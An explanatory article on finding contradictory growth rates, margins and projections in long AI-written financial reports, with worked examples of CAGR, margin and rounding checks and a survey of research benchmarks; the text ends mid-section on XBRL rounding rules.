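# Contradictory growth rates, margins and projections within long AI-generated reports

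## How AI agents write long financial reports

The assumptions section of a company report gives revenue growth of 12% a year, but the revenue figures in the forecast table a few pages later work out to about 9% a year. Both rates describe the same revenue over the same years, so at least one is wrong, and a reader who sees only one has no way to tell. Human analysts make this mistake too, but AI systems now write some of these reports from start to finish. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes financial agents that take in company filings and return analyst-style memos with no human drafting step.

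A report agent is a language-model system that plans, searches, calculates and writes a long document with little human help. The language model generates text based on the text in its input. Software makes the system an agent by running the model in a loop. When the model outputs a request for a web search or a calculation, the software passes it to the right tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again for the next step.

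Companies usually sell report agents under the name "deep research". OpenAI's user guide *Deep research* (2025) describes the product as a ChatGPT agent that scans many sources and produces a structured report with citations. Users can follow the run and interrupt it to change the focus or the sources, but do not have to, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Other products are specific to finance. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released ten agents for financial work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists a model builder, which creates and maintains financial models from filings and data feeds, and a separate market researcher, which tracks developments in a sector. *MaRGen* (2025) presents a group of agents that query databases, analyse the data,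 draw charts and write a six-page market report in seven minutes for about a dollar.

### From request to report

Agents differ in design, and papers use different names for the stages. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into query planning, knowledge acquisition, memory management and answer generation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase, describes a loop in which the agent plans, searches, reads, extracts, synthesises and verifies. Seven steps are convenient for following a number through a financial report: plan, search, read, extract, calculate, write and merge.

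Planning turns a request such as "assess this company's shares" into an outline and a list of data to find. In logs from OpenAI's product, Haque and colleagues saw the agent split the job into quantitative tasks (past financial statements, forecasts, valuation) and qualitative ones (competitive position, risks, use of capital), each with its own data requirements. Some planners are more detailed. The one in *FinNextAssist* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) specifies the kind of evidence each item in the future report needs, the source to consult and a test the value must pass.

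The agent then searches for and reads sources, which may be regulatory filings, market data services or ordinary web pages. The same company's revenue can appear in all of them. The agent saves what it needs from each page as a short note. In *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a note holds a compact statement of evidence, its citation and the section of the outline it belongs to. FinNextAssist also records the reporting period and the unit or currency, because "revenue of 4.2 billion" is of little use without them.

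A model can write a number such as a growth rate directly, generating the digits in the same way as the words around them, or it can call a program to calculate the figure. Li and colleagues use programs for ratios, returns and currency conversion. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, also includes tools for calculation and valuation.

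Agents often write long reports one section at a time. Mind2Report's agent retrieves the notes for each section and uses the preceding part of the report to keep the discussion continuous. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system for reports that mix text with charts, gives its writer only the titles, summaries and subsection structures of the earlier sections. The writer also uses the research notes for its own section and can search the web again when those notes fall short.

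Merging joins the sections into one document. In Ma and colleagues' system, a final component removes uncited references, combines duplicates, and renumbers the references and charts across the whole report. These steps do not compare the revenue growth in one section with the revenue growth in another. FinNextAssist does include a check of that general kind, such as whether components add up to their totals.

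Some systems don't run the whole loop. Two of the four configurations that Luo and colleagues used to write investment memos received all the source documents in a single prompt and wrote the memo in one pass. The other two worked through agent-style command-line tools.

### Growth rates, margins and projections

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over a period, divided by its starting value. Revenue that rises from $200 million to $210 million in a year has grown 5%.

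Over several years, reports usually quote the compound annual growth rate, or CAGR: the constant yearly rate that takes the starting value to the ending value. With n yearly steps between the two,

CAGR = (end / start)^(1/n) − 1.

Revenue of 100 million in 2026 and 121 million in 2028 gives a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of (121/100)^(1/2) − 1, or 10%. The exponent is 1/2 because the table's three columns, for 2026, 2027 and 2028, span only two yearly steps. The formula uses only the first and last years, so the CAGR would be 10% whether revenue in 2027 was 105 million or 115 million.

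A margin is a profit measure divided by revenue for the same period. An operating profit of 30 million on revenue of 200 million is an operating margin of 15%. A company has several margins at once, so the type must be specified. The module on past and present results in *Company Analysis*, part of CFA Institute's curriculum for investment analysts, lists gross, operating and net margins. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods or services sold. Operating profit also deducts the cost of running the business, and net profit deducts all expenses, including interest and tax. The company in the example above might also have a gross margin of 40% and a net margin of 9%.

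A projection, or forecast, is a figure for a period that has not yet finished, such as revenue of 231 million in 2028. It is based on assumptions about growth, prices or costs. When the report comes out, there is no actual result to compare it with, but readers can check whether it follows from the assumptions printed beside it.

A stated figure appears directly in the report, like the 12% in the opening example. An implied figure is the value calculated from other numbers in the report, like the 9%. A derived figure is any number that should follow from others by a formula; if two divisions earn 120 million and 80 million, total revenue is a derived figure of 200 million. The same number can therefore have different stated and implied values. For example, if the text states an operating margin of 15% but the table shows an operating profit of 28 million on revenue of 200 million, the implied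 margin is 14%.

### Where the same figures recur

An equity research report assesses whether a company's shares are worth buying. It can run from several pages to dozens, and its main numbers appear repeatedly. Reports on companies have no standard format, as CFA Institute's *Equity Research Report Essentials* notes, but thorough ones share most of their parts.

| Part of the report | What it usually contains | Figures it shares with other parts |
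|---|---|---|
| Summary | Recommendation, target share price, headline forecast | Growth rate, margin, target price |
| Assumptions | Expected growth and margins, with reasons | The rates behind the forecast table |
| Forecast table | Revenue, costs and profit for each year | Yearly values that imply a growth rate and a margin |
| Valuation | An estimate of what the shares are worth | Forecast profit or cash flow, long-run growth |
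| Risks | Events that would change the forecast | The main forecast, before and after the event |

These parts depend on one another in a definite order. In CFA Institute's *Introduction to Financial Statement Modeling*, a financial model begins with a revenue forecast, followed by the forecast income statement, balance sheet and statement of cash flows. The forecasting module of CFA Institute's *Company Analysis* adds that operating expense forecasts should be consistent with the revenue forecast, and that forecasts of items such as inventory typically combine efficiency ratios with revenue and expenses. Analysts then use these forecasts to value the company. One common method, the discounted cash flow model, adds up the cash an analyst expects the company to generate, counting later cash for less than earlier cash. If the growth assumption changes from 12% to 9%, nearly every number calculated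 after it has to change too, including the target price in the summary on page one.

Analysts may also prepare several scenarios, each with its own growth rate and profits. A report can then correctly include growth rates of both 12% and 9%, as long as it identifies the scenario for each.

Market reports, which cover a whole industry, have fewer accounting tables but also repeat figures. They typically give a market's current size, its projected size in a future year and the CAGR between the two. If the years are known, any two of these figures determine the third. A company forecast can also start from such figures. For example, a 4% share of a $5 billion market implies revenue of $200 million, which should match the revenue in the company's forecast.

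*FinDeepResearch* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tests report agents on 64 listed companies, using a template with six main sections, 18 subsections and 18 tables. The second section sets out the financial statements and the main ratios, the third uses the same material to analyse profitability and summarise performance, and the sixth includes the price-to-earnings ratio, which divides the share price by earnings per share. An agent can copy revenue and profit correctly and still get the margin wrong, and *FinDeepResearch* grades recognising a number in a source separately from calculating a new one.

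### Why length matters

Every figure that a report repeats or derives creates at least one more pair of numbers that must agree. A table alone can create many such pairs. For example, a forecast table for 2026 to 2030 might have rows for revenue, revenue growth, operating profit and operating margin. It would contain five margins and four growth rates, since 2026 has no earlier column to compare with. Each of these nine figures must agree with two other cells. If the table also splits revenue into three divisions, the divisions must add up to total revenue in each of the five years.

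The prose then repeats some of the numbers. If one growth rate appears ten times, the writer, human or machine, has to get all ten mentions right. Ten mentions form 45 pairs (n mentions form n(n − 1)/2), but a checker needs only nine comparisons against a single reference value.

Even short documents are dense. The memos that Luo and colleagues studied had seven sections and a limit of 1,200 words, plus a table of six to eight metrics. On average each contained between 48 and 63 separate claims, depending on the agent, and these included computed changes and comparisons as well as plain values. The same paper gives a simple formula for why this matters. If each of n claims is wrong with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that a document contains at least one wrong claim is

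1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a document with ten claims and 45% in one with sixty. The same arithmetic applies to pairs of figures that might disagree. It is only a guide, and Luo and colleagues do not use it for prediction, because errors may cluster by company or by metric. In a forecast table, for example, changing only the 2027 revenue makes the growth rates for 2027 and 2028 and the margin for 2027 all inconsistent with it.

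Haque and colleagues estimate that grading a single equity report takes each annotator roughly tens of hours. Because careful reading is so slow, researchers often use a language model as a judge, which scores the text according to written instructions. The instructions typically assign the judge a role, define the quality to assess, and describe what earns each grade. Haque and colleagues' judge rates coherence from poor to excellent, under a definition that rules out contradictions among the narrative, tables, assumptions, dates and cited facts. Xiao and colleagues' judge awards zero to four points for each item on a list specific to the question. Ma and colleagues' judge looks for factual and logical contradictions within the report and converts their number into a score. A list of contradictions can show the reader which two numbers disagree, which a low coherence grade may not do.

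Recall and precision measure how well any such check works, whether a person, a model or a program carries it out. Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. If a report contains ten contradictions and a check raises eight flags, six of them correct and each for a different contradiction, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A check that flagged every number in the report would have perfect recall, but its user would still have to read the whole report.

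## What counts as a contradiction between two figures

A check's recall and precision depend on which pairs of figures count as real errors, and many figures in a report differ for good reasons. An internal contradiction is a pair of passages in one report that cannot both be true of the same quantity, where the report gives no explanation. For two figures, this means four conditions, all of which must hold:

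1. Both passages concern the same quantity.
2. They share the same period, unit and scope and, in a forecast, the same scenario.
3. At the precision printed, no reading makes both true.
4. The report contains no explanation that reconciles them.

### What a number refers to

A number's binding is the information that fixes what it refers to. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial agents, records it as five elements: entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The first four match the labels in XBRL, a standard for attaching machine-readable tags to numbers in company filings. Scope distinguishes, for example, one firm's holdings from those of the group it belongs to.

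A forecast needs a sixth element, the scenario. XBRL can record this too. Oracle's *Glossary of XBRL and Disclosure Management Terms* defines the context of a tagged number as an entity, a period and an optional scenario, such as "Actual".

| Element | Question it answers | Example | A different binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose figure is it? | The company | Its main competitor |
| Concept | What does it measure? | Operating margin | Gross margin |
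| Period | What time does it cover? | Fiscal 2026 | Calendar 2026 |
| Unit | What unit or currency is it in? | US dollars | Euros |
| Scope | How much does it include? | All divisions | One division |
| Scenario | Which assumptions does it rest on? | Base case | Optimistic case |

A sentence rarely states all six. "Revenue grows 12% a year" gives only the concept and the unit. The reader has to get the entity from the report's title and the scenario from a section heading, and may not find the period anywhere.

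### Applying the conditions

If a report assumes 12% revenue growth but its table implies 9%, both figures appear to describe the same quantity. Wording is an unreliable guide to whether two figures do. "Sales" and "revenue" usually mean the same thing, so sales growth of 12% and revenue growth of 9% probably conflict. But "margin" can mean gross margin in one paragraph and operating margin in the next.

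Two different growth rates can both be correct if they cover different periods. Suppose revenue is 200 million in 2025 and the forecast table shows 224, 241 and 259 million for the next three years. Growth is 12% in 2026, and the compound annual growth rate from 2025 to 2028 is 9%. The report is consistent if its assumptions section gives 12% for 2026 alone. But if that section gives 12% a year through 2028, it contradicts the table, because revenue in 2028 would then be 281 million.

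Currency can create the same gap. Revenue that grows 9% in euros grows 12% in dollars if the euro gains about 2.8% against the dollar. A difference in scope can also create it. *CLASH* (2026), a method for finding conflicts between policy documents, treats two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both. A university's leave policy for faculty doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee is subject to both. Similarly, growth of 12% in one division doesn't contradict growth of 9% in another.

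Rounding can also make two printed values differ. XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* (2025) compares 2,500, stated to the nearest hundred, with 2,000, stated to the nearest thousand. These are compatible because an exact value of 2,480 would round to both. Rounding can't explain the difference when both figures have the same precision. XBRL International's *ESEF Errors and Common Pitfalls*, a guide to mistakes in European company filings, shows a report with investing cash flows of €23,008 million in one place and €23,007 million in another, both to the nearest million. These figures contradict each other because at least one is wrong, even though the difference is too small to matter to most investors.

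An explanation reconciles two figures only if it accounts for the gap between them. A note that the growth forecast fell from 12% to 9% after weak first-quarter results does this, provided it's clear which rate the report now uses. Rounding wouldn't account for a three-point gap, so a note that "figures may not add up because of rounding" isn't enough. The explanation can be anywhere in the report, including a footnote thirty pages later, so a checker who has read only the two passages can't rule out that one exists.

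### Two published definitions

Ma and colleagues instruct TVIR's language-model judge to count two or more statements as a contradiction if, taken at face value, they "cannot all be true at the same time" and the report gives no clear explanation, condition or update that resolves the conflict. Their first example is a quantity, such as a growth rate, that is given conflicting values with no mention of different subsamples, filters or dates.

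This definition also covers conflicts that involve no numbers, such as a recommendation that contradicts the report's own results. It does not cover citation problems or whether statements are true. Inconsistent terminology counts only if it leads to a direct conflict about the same thing. A repeated conflict counts once, so if a report states 12% growth in four places and its table implies 9%, it has one contradiction.

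*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contradiction for a different task, judging models' answers to questions about images. The judge has to point to two specific, incompatible passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, time and measurement convention. The answer must not have withdrawn either passage. Unit conversions, results under different stated assumptions, hedged alternatives and answers that are simply wrong don't count.

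The two definitions agree on clear cases but can differ when labels are missing. Suppose a report gives the 2026 operating margin as 15% on page 2 and 12% on page 9. Ma and colleagues' judge should count this as a contradiction, because the figures conflict at face value and the report doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' judge would first have to establish that both margins use the same measurement convention, which may not be clear from the report.

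Instructions to judges also differ in how strictly statements should be read. Ma and colleagues ask for the strictest possible reading. *PICon* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI personas stay consistent in interviews, uses a principle of charity, under which the judge must choose a reading that avoids a conflict whenever a statement has one. Charity suits conversation, where people speak loosely, but it is riskier in a financial report, because a reader who picks the wrong reading may value the company on the wrong margin.

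A strict reading also has a drawback, since it groups together problems that need different repairs. A separate verdict, "missing label", is useful for two figures that can both be true when the report contains evidence of how they differ but no label beside them. The writer can fix a missing label by adding a word or two, whereas a contradiction requires a new number or a new explanation. If the report contains no evidence of a difference, the pair is best treated as a contradiction.

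Wang and colleagues' exemption for hedged statements needs care with forecasts, because nearly all forecasts are hedged. "Revenue will probably grow 12%" and "revenue will probably grow 9%" still conflict if both are the report's central estimate for the same year. "Growth could reach 12%" is compatible with an expected 9%, because it describes a possibility. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, similarly doesn't count a practice as contradicting a commitment if the commitment's hedged wording permits it.

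### Direct and implied conflicts

Two figures can conflict directly, when both are printed, or by implication, when the conflict becomes visible only after a calculation. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had financial experts insert inconsistencies into professional documents, and their examples include both types. In a direct conflict, the text gives "free cash" for fiscal 2023 as $32,813,163, while the table beside it shows $38,813,163. In an implied one, a school district's enrolment table has a total of 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. A search for mismatched totals would miss this error because 5,208 isn't printed anywhere.

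*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on the number of reasoning steps needed to detect a conflict. An explicit conflict takes at most one step, and an implicit one takes at least two across different pieces of evidence. The conflict between a stated 12% and a table that works out to 9% is implicit. If the report also printed "CAGR: 9%" under the table, it would contain an explicit conflict as well.

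Implied conflicts are also harder to repair. In the free cash example, the error is in one of two numbers, but in the enrolment table it could be in the total or any of the five rows, and more than one of them could be wrong.

### Hard cases

Nominal growth includes the effect of rising prices and real growth removes it, so the two can differ without contradiction. If a report gives nominal revenue growth of 9.2%, real growth of 6.5% and inflation of 2.5%, the figures are consistent, because 1.092 / 1.025 − 1 is 6.5%. Subtracting inflation from nominal growth gives only an approximation, 6.7%, which might lead a checker to raise a false alarm. If the report calls both figures "revenue growth" but mentions the inflation adjustment elsewhere, the fault is a missing label. If it labels both correctly but gives inflation as 4%, the figures contradict each other, because real growth would then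 be 5.0%.

A reported margin uses profit as it appears in the accounts, while an adjusted margin leaves out items that management considers unusual. Suppose a company has revenue of 200 million and an operating profit of 24 million after a restructuring cost of 6 million. Its reported operating margin is 12%, and adding back the 6 million gives an adjusted margin of 15%. The two figures are compatible if they are labelled as reported and adjusted. If both are called "operating margin" and the restructuring cost is in a table, the problem is a missing label. But if the report attributes the whole three-point gap to a restructuring cost of 2 million, that is a contradiction, because 2 million would explain only one point.

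Two figures can be correctly labeled and still not be comparable. A reported margin of 12% for 2025 followed by an adjusted margin of 15% for 2026 looks like an improvement, even if the business hasn't changed. The figures don't contradict each other, but a claim that profitability rose may be false.

**Fiscal and calendar years.** A company's fiscal year ends in June, so its fiscal 2026 runs from July 2025 to June 2026. Its revenue in the five half-years from July 2024 to December 2026 is 98, 102, 106, 114 and 119 million. Fiscal 2026 revenue is 220 million, up 10% from 200 million the year before. Calendar 2026 revenue is 233 million, up 12% from 208 million. A report can print both growth rates if it names the type of year. If it writes "2026" for both but mentions the June year-end elsewhere, the fault is a missing label. An agent that takes its starting value from the fiscal series and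 its ending value from the calendar series gets 233 / 200 − 1, or 16.5%, which is growth over eighteen months. If the report prints that rate as annual growth for either fiscal or calendar 2026, the rate contradicts the revenue figures.

A report can give different figures for a base case and an optimistic case without contradicting itself, as long as it names both scenarios. For example, revenue that starts at 200 million and grows for three years reaches 259 million at 9% a year in the base case and 281 million at 12% in the optimistic case. A chart that shows 281 million without naming the scenario is missing a label. A summary that says "we expect growth of 12% a year" is more serious. Readers take an expected growth rate to be the main forecast, so the summary contradicts the base case of 9%. A valuation headed "base case" that uses 281 million also contradicts it, though readers have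 to trace the number back to the forecast to notice.

A report may put the total market at $5 billion, growing 6% a year, and the segment the company sells to at $1.2 billion, growing 11%. These growth rates don't contradict each other, because they cover different scopes. If the summary gives 11% as the growth rate of "the market" while another section gives 6%, the summary has left out the name of the segment.

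Growth rates for a market and its parts can contradict one another even though they differ in scope, so a checker who dismisses every pair with different scopes will miss some contradictions. If a $5 billion market grows 6% to $5.3 billion, and a $1.2 billion segment of it grows 11% to $1.332 billion, the rest of the market must grow from $3.8 billion to $3.968 billion, or about 4.4%. If another section gives 8% growth for the rest of the market, the parts imply total growth of 8.7%, which contradicts the 6% stated for the same total.

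### Errors that are not contradictions

A factual error is a mismatch between a report and the world. If a company's filing shows revenue of 200 million for 2025 and the report uses 210 million throughout, every growth rate and margin in the report can be consistent with the wrong number. A reader would need the filing to find the mistake. Ma et al. and Lovering et al. both exclude such errors from their definitions. When two figures contradict each other, a reader can tell from the report alone that something is wrong, but usually not which figure.

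A misattributed number is a real number attached to the wrong subject, such as a competitor's net margin of 9% printed as the company's own. *NumTrace* calls this error "right number, wrong account". If the report repeats the 9% everywhere, it doesn't contradict itself. If its income statement implies a net margin of 11%, the misattribution also creates a contradiction, which a checker can find by dividing net profit by revenue.

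An inaccurate forecast is different from a contradiction. If a report forecasts growth of 9% and the company grows 4%, the forecast was wrong, but it may still have followed from the report's stated assumptions. Haque and colleagues therefore score forecast accuracy separately from coherence. On their measure, revenue forecasts by analysts at one research firm had an average error of 10.6%, compared with 18.7% to 24.7% for four AI agents. These errors do not measure how often the reports contradicted themselves.

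Two runs of the same agent can also disagree. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. For each pair of reports, they measured overlap by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. They tested only one question on one agent and didn't compare figures, but reports that draw on such different sources could easily arrive at different growth rates. If one run forecasts 9% and the next 12%, the user has a reason to doubt both, but each report may still contain no contradictions. Combining the forecast from one run with the valuation from the other in a single document would create a contradiction.

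## Recomputing growth rates, margins and projections

A few lines of arithmetic can expose an implied conflict between figures. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right inputs, counting the years and deciding how large a gap rounding could explain.

An invented report on an invented company will serve as the example. Its assumptions section says that revenue grows 12% a year from 2025 to 2030 and that the EBITDA margin reaches 25% by 2030. Its forecast table, also invented, is in millions of dollars:

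| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment revenue | 150 | 160 | 171 | 183 | 196 | 210 |
| Services revenue | 50 | 58 | 67 | 77 | 88 | 100 |
| Total revenue | 200 | 218 | 238 | 260 | 284 | 310 |
| EBITDA | 40 | 44 | 48 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation spreads the cost of a physical asset, such as a machine, over the years in which the company uses it. Amortisation does the same for intangible assets such as patents. EBITDA is roughly operating profit with those two charges added back.

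### Checking the growth rate and the margin

Revenue that starts at V₀ and grows at a constant yearly rate g is V₀(1 + g) after one year, V₀(1 + g)² after two and V₀(1 + g)ⁿ after n. Setting the last expression equal to the final value Vₙ and solving for g gives the CAGR formula, (Vₙ / V₀)^(1/n) − 1. For the invented company, the result is (310/200)^(1/5) − 1, or 9.2%, but the assumptions section has 12%.

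The same check can be done forwards, which avoids taking a fifth root. At 12% a year, revenue of $200 million grows to $224 million, $251 million, $281 million, $315 million and about $352 million. The company would pass $310 million in 2029, a year earlier than in the table, and its 2030 revenue would be $42 million higher.

The margin takes one division. EBITDA of 65 on revenue of 310 is 21%, and a 25% margin would need EBITDA of $77.5 million.

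The two contradictions compound. If both assumptions held, EBITDA in 2030 would be 25% of $352 million, or $88 million, 36% more than the $65 million in the table. An analyst valuing the company on its 2030 EBITDA would get a very different price from each figure.

Neither calculation shows which number is wrong. Any one of three changes would make the growth rate match the endpoints. The stated rate could be 9.2%, 2030 revenue could be $352 million, or 2025 revenue could be $176 million. Revenue in the table grows by 9.0% in the first year and 9.2% in each of the other four, whereas a single mistyped revenue figure would cause an odd jump next to it. The stated 12% is therefore more likely to be wrong, unless the whole table comes from an older version of the forecast.

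### Counting the years

The table has six yearly columns, but revenue grows only five times between the first and the last. Using six periods gives a CAGR of 7.6%. Using four, the number of columns between those for 2025 and 2030, gives 11.6%, which rounds to the 12% in the assumptions section. A writer who made that mistake would get the 12% rate, and a checker who repeated it would wrongly confirm it.

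A phrase such as "over three years" can leave unclear how many annual growth steps to count. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), a set of financial test questions, includes one on the compound growth of net profit at the solar company CSI Solar "for the three years from 2022 to 2024". The model used profits of 2,157 million yuan for 2022 and 2,247 million for 2024 and assumed two steps between them, which would give 2.1% a year. The benchmark marks the two steps as a mistake and lists 3.005 as the correct answer. But three steps between the same profits would give 1.4%, so the step count alone can't explain the difference.

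The base year probably explains the discrepancy. As a proportion, 3.005 means growth of about 300% a year, and reaching 2,247 million yuan after three years at that rate requires a starting profit of only about 35 million. The benchmark apparently starts from 2021, so that 2022, 2023 and 2024 each contribute one year of growth. Both readings of the question are reasonable, but one gives 2.1% and the other 300%. A report can remove the ambiguity by printing the base year beside the rate, for example "9.2% a year from a 2025 base to 2030".

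The model in that example also wrote the exponent as 1/0.5, which equals 2, so the formula squares the ratio of the two profits instead of taking its square root.

Single-year growth can also be calculated from the wrong base period. A company's balance sheet for the end of March often shows the balance at the end of December beside it, but year-on-year growth compares March with the previous March. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a model that used the correct base when it had to calculate only growth in net assets. When the model had to fill a table with four year-on-year measures for another company, it used the start-of-year balance and reported a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. An error of about one percentage point with the right sign looks plausible, and detecting it requires the missing figure for the previous March.

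### Averages, percentage points and losses

Revenue that rises 50% and then falls 20% goes from 100 to 150 to 120. The two yearly rates average 15%, but the compound rate is (120/100)^(1/2) − 1, or 9.5%. Growth of 15% a year would have taken revenue to 132. The simple average is always higher than the compound rate unless growth is the same every year, and the gap widens the more growth varies from year to year.

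FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics* documents a model that forecast Coca-Cola's revenue from the average of its yearly growth rates for 2019 to 2023. The model miscalculated the average as 5.34% instead of 5.84% and carried the error into its projections for 2025 and 2026. Because revenue fell 11.41% in one of the years averaged, even the correct average was higher than the compound growth rate for the period.

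A similar shortcut divides total growth by the number of years. The invented company's revenue grows 55% in five years, and 55/5 is 11%. This is closer to the stated 12% than to the true 9.2%, so a quick mental check could miss the error.

Changes in margins need different care because a margin is already a percentage. A rise from 20% to 25% is an increase of five percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. A 5% rise, taken literally, lifts a 20% margin only to 21%. The invented company's margin is 20% in 2025 and 21% in 2030, so perhaps someone planned an improvement of five points and applied 5% in a spreadsheet. That would explain the mistake, but the 21% still contradicts the assumptions section, which gives a margin of 25% for 2030.

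The CAGR formula also needs a positive starting value. If EBITDA goes from a loss of $10 million to a profit of $40 million over five years, the ratio of end to start is −4, and the formula returns −232% a year for a company that has become profitable. Over four years, it has no real result because −4 has no real fourth root. When both values are losses, the result looks normal but has the wrong sign. For example, a loss that shrinks from $40 million to $10 million over five years gives −24% a year. Growth from a starting value of zero is undefined.

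A growth rate can be calculated from a tiny positive starting value, but it is nearly useless. Growth from $1 million to $40 million over five years is 109% a year. But if both figures are rounded to the nearest million, the true rate could be anywhere from 92% to 141%. In all these cases, the report should give the change in dollars, and a checker should compare that figure.

Language models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *FinVeriQA* (2026) compared several models' answers with exact results from code. Mistral-7B, a small, older model, got 29% of the problems right and none of those on gross margin or year-on-year change. It turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%, and a gross margin of 42.63% into 23.93%. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, reached 72% but lost the minus sign in every change it got wrong. GPT-5 solved 49 of 50 problems. Python made no errors and was about 1.9 million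 times faster per calculation than GPT-5, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model. However, someone still has to give the program the correct number of periods, since it will calculate 1.55 to the power of 1/4 as exactly as 1.55 to the power of 1/5.

### Other figures that must agree

The same approach works for any figures linked by an identity, an equation that holds by definition. The table below applies several identities to the invented report. Its last column lists common reasons a mismatch may not be an error.

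| Figures | What must hold | In the invented report | When a mismatch may be innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments and total | Segment revenues add up to total revenue | 210 + 100 = 310 | Segments sell to each other, and the total leaves those sales out |
| Segment growth and total growth | Total growth lies between the slowest and the fastest segment | 9.2% lies between 7.0% and 14.9% | The report omits a segment |
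| Yearly growth and total growth | The yearly growth factors multiply to the total | 1.090 × 1.092⁴ = 1.55 | One year uses a restated base |
| Revenue, margin and profit | Profit growth factor = revenue growth factor × new margin / old margin | 1.55 × 20.97 / 20 = 1.625, which is 65/40 | The two margins use different definitions of profit |
| Shares of a whole | Shares sum to 100% | 67.7% + 32.3% = 100% | Categories overlap, or the report leaves out "other" |
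| Price, volume and revenue | (1 + price growth) × (1 + volume growth) = 1 + revenue growth | Price growth of 3% and volume growth of 6% would give 9.2% | The mix of products changes |
| EBITDA and operating profit | EBITDA − depreciation − amortisation = operating profit | If the two charges total 15, operating profit is 50 | One of the two profits is an adjusted figure |

Some of these tests are stronger than others. Total growth is a weighted average of the segments' growth rates, so it has to lie between them. If both segments grew less than 10% a year, total growth of 12% would be impossible, and a reader could tell without any revenue figures. The invented report passes this test despite its error, since 12% lies between 7.0% and 14.9%.

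Weighting each segment by its starting share of revenue makes the test more precise. Equipment starts with 75% of revenue and grows 40% over the five years, while services starts with 25% and grows 100%. Total growth is therefore 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 100%, or 55%, which again works out to 9.2% a year. The weights have to apply to total growth over the period, because applying them to the segments' compound annual rates gives only 8.9%. That method misses the rise in services' share of revenue over the period.

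The profit identity is useful because reports often discuss revenue, margins and profit in separate sections. In the invented table, EBITDA grows 10.2% a year. The assumptions imply 17.1%, because revenue would grow by a factor of 1.762 and the margin would rise from 20% to 25%. If the summary gave EBITDA growth as "about 17%", it would agree with the assumptions but contradict the table.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer of scientific papers that uses some of the same tests. Its eleven fixed types of numerical check include row and column totals, ratios, differences and percentages that should sum to 100. None is specific to compound growth, so a version for financial reports would need one.

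### How much difference rounding allows

Most printed figures are rounded, so an implied figure is really a range. Revenue of $200 million, to the nearest million, could be anything from 199.5 to 200.5, and revenue of $310 million anything from 309.5 to 310.5. Growth is lowest if revenue starts as high and ends as low as those ranges permit:

(309.5 / 200.5)^(1/5) − 1 = 9.07%.

It is highest in the opposite case:

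(310.5 / 199.5)^(1/5) − 1 = 9.25%.

The stated rate is also rounded, so a printed "12%" could be anything from 11.5% to 12.5%. The two ranges don't overlap, so no exact revenues could produce all three printed numbers. The implied margin is between 20.8% and 21.2%, also far below the 24.5% needed to round to 25%.

The number of digits in the stated rate also matters. A growth rate of "9%" would be consistent with the table, because it covers 8.5% to 9.5%, while "9.0%" would not, because it covers only 8.95% to 9.05%. The error is trivial for an investor, but it shows that the writer didn't derive the rate from the printed revenues.

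Small rounding differences grow in a projection. If a report starts from $200 million and states growth of "9%" a year for five years, rounding in those two figures could put final revenue between $300 million and $316 million. A checker who multiplies by exactly 1.09 each year gets $308 million and might wrongly object to a table that shows $310 million. If the stated growth were "12%", the range would be $344 million to $361 million, and rounding could not explain the table's figure.

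Sometimes rounding leaves too little information to check a growth rate. Suppose the report printed the same revenues in billions, as $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion. The first could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 and the second anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so annual growth could be anywhere from 0% to 18.5%. A stated 12% fits, but so would 3%, so the check is inconclusive. It should report this as a separate result, because a reader might otherwise take "no contradiction found" to mean that the rate is right. One more digit would be enough, because $0.20 billion and $0.31 billion put annual growth between 8.3% and 10.1%, which rules out 12%.

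A checker might instead use a fixed tolerance and ignore any difference under half a percentage point. This is simpler, but it would accept a stated 9.6% against the invented table's 9.2%, although rounding can't explain the gap. It would also reject a stated 12% where $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion give 8.4% at face value, although 12% could be correct.

### The rule for company filings

Accountants have had to solve the same problem for filings tagged in XBRL, where rules specify for software which items should add up to which totals. The original rules effectively required the rounded figures to add up exactly. *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (Warren, 2022) gives an example of why this fails. A company has debtors of €12,141,123 and cash of €45,441,321, for current assets of €57,582,444. In millions, to one decimal place, these become 12.1, 45.4 and 57.6. Each is correctly rounded,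 but 12.1 and 45.4 add up to 57.5.

Warren's replacement principle is that printed values are consistent if some set of actual values could have been rounded to them and also satisfies the calculation. XBRL International (2022) turned this into a formula in the proposed text of a specification called Calculations 1.1. A value v, reported to d decimal places, has the interval

[v − 0.5 × 10^(−d), v + 0.5 × 10^(−d)].

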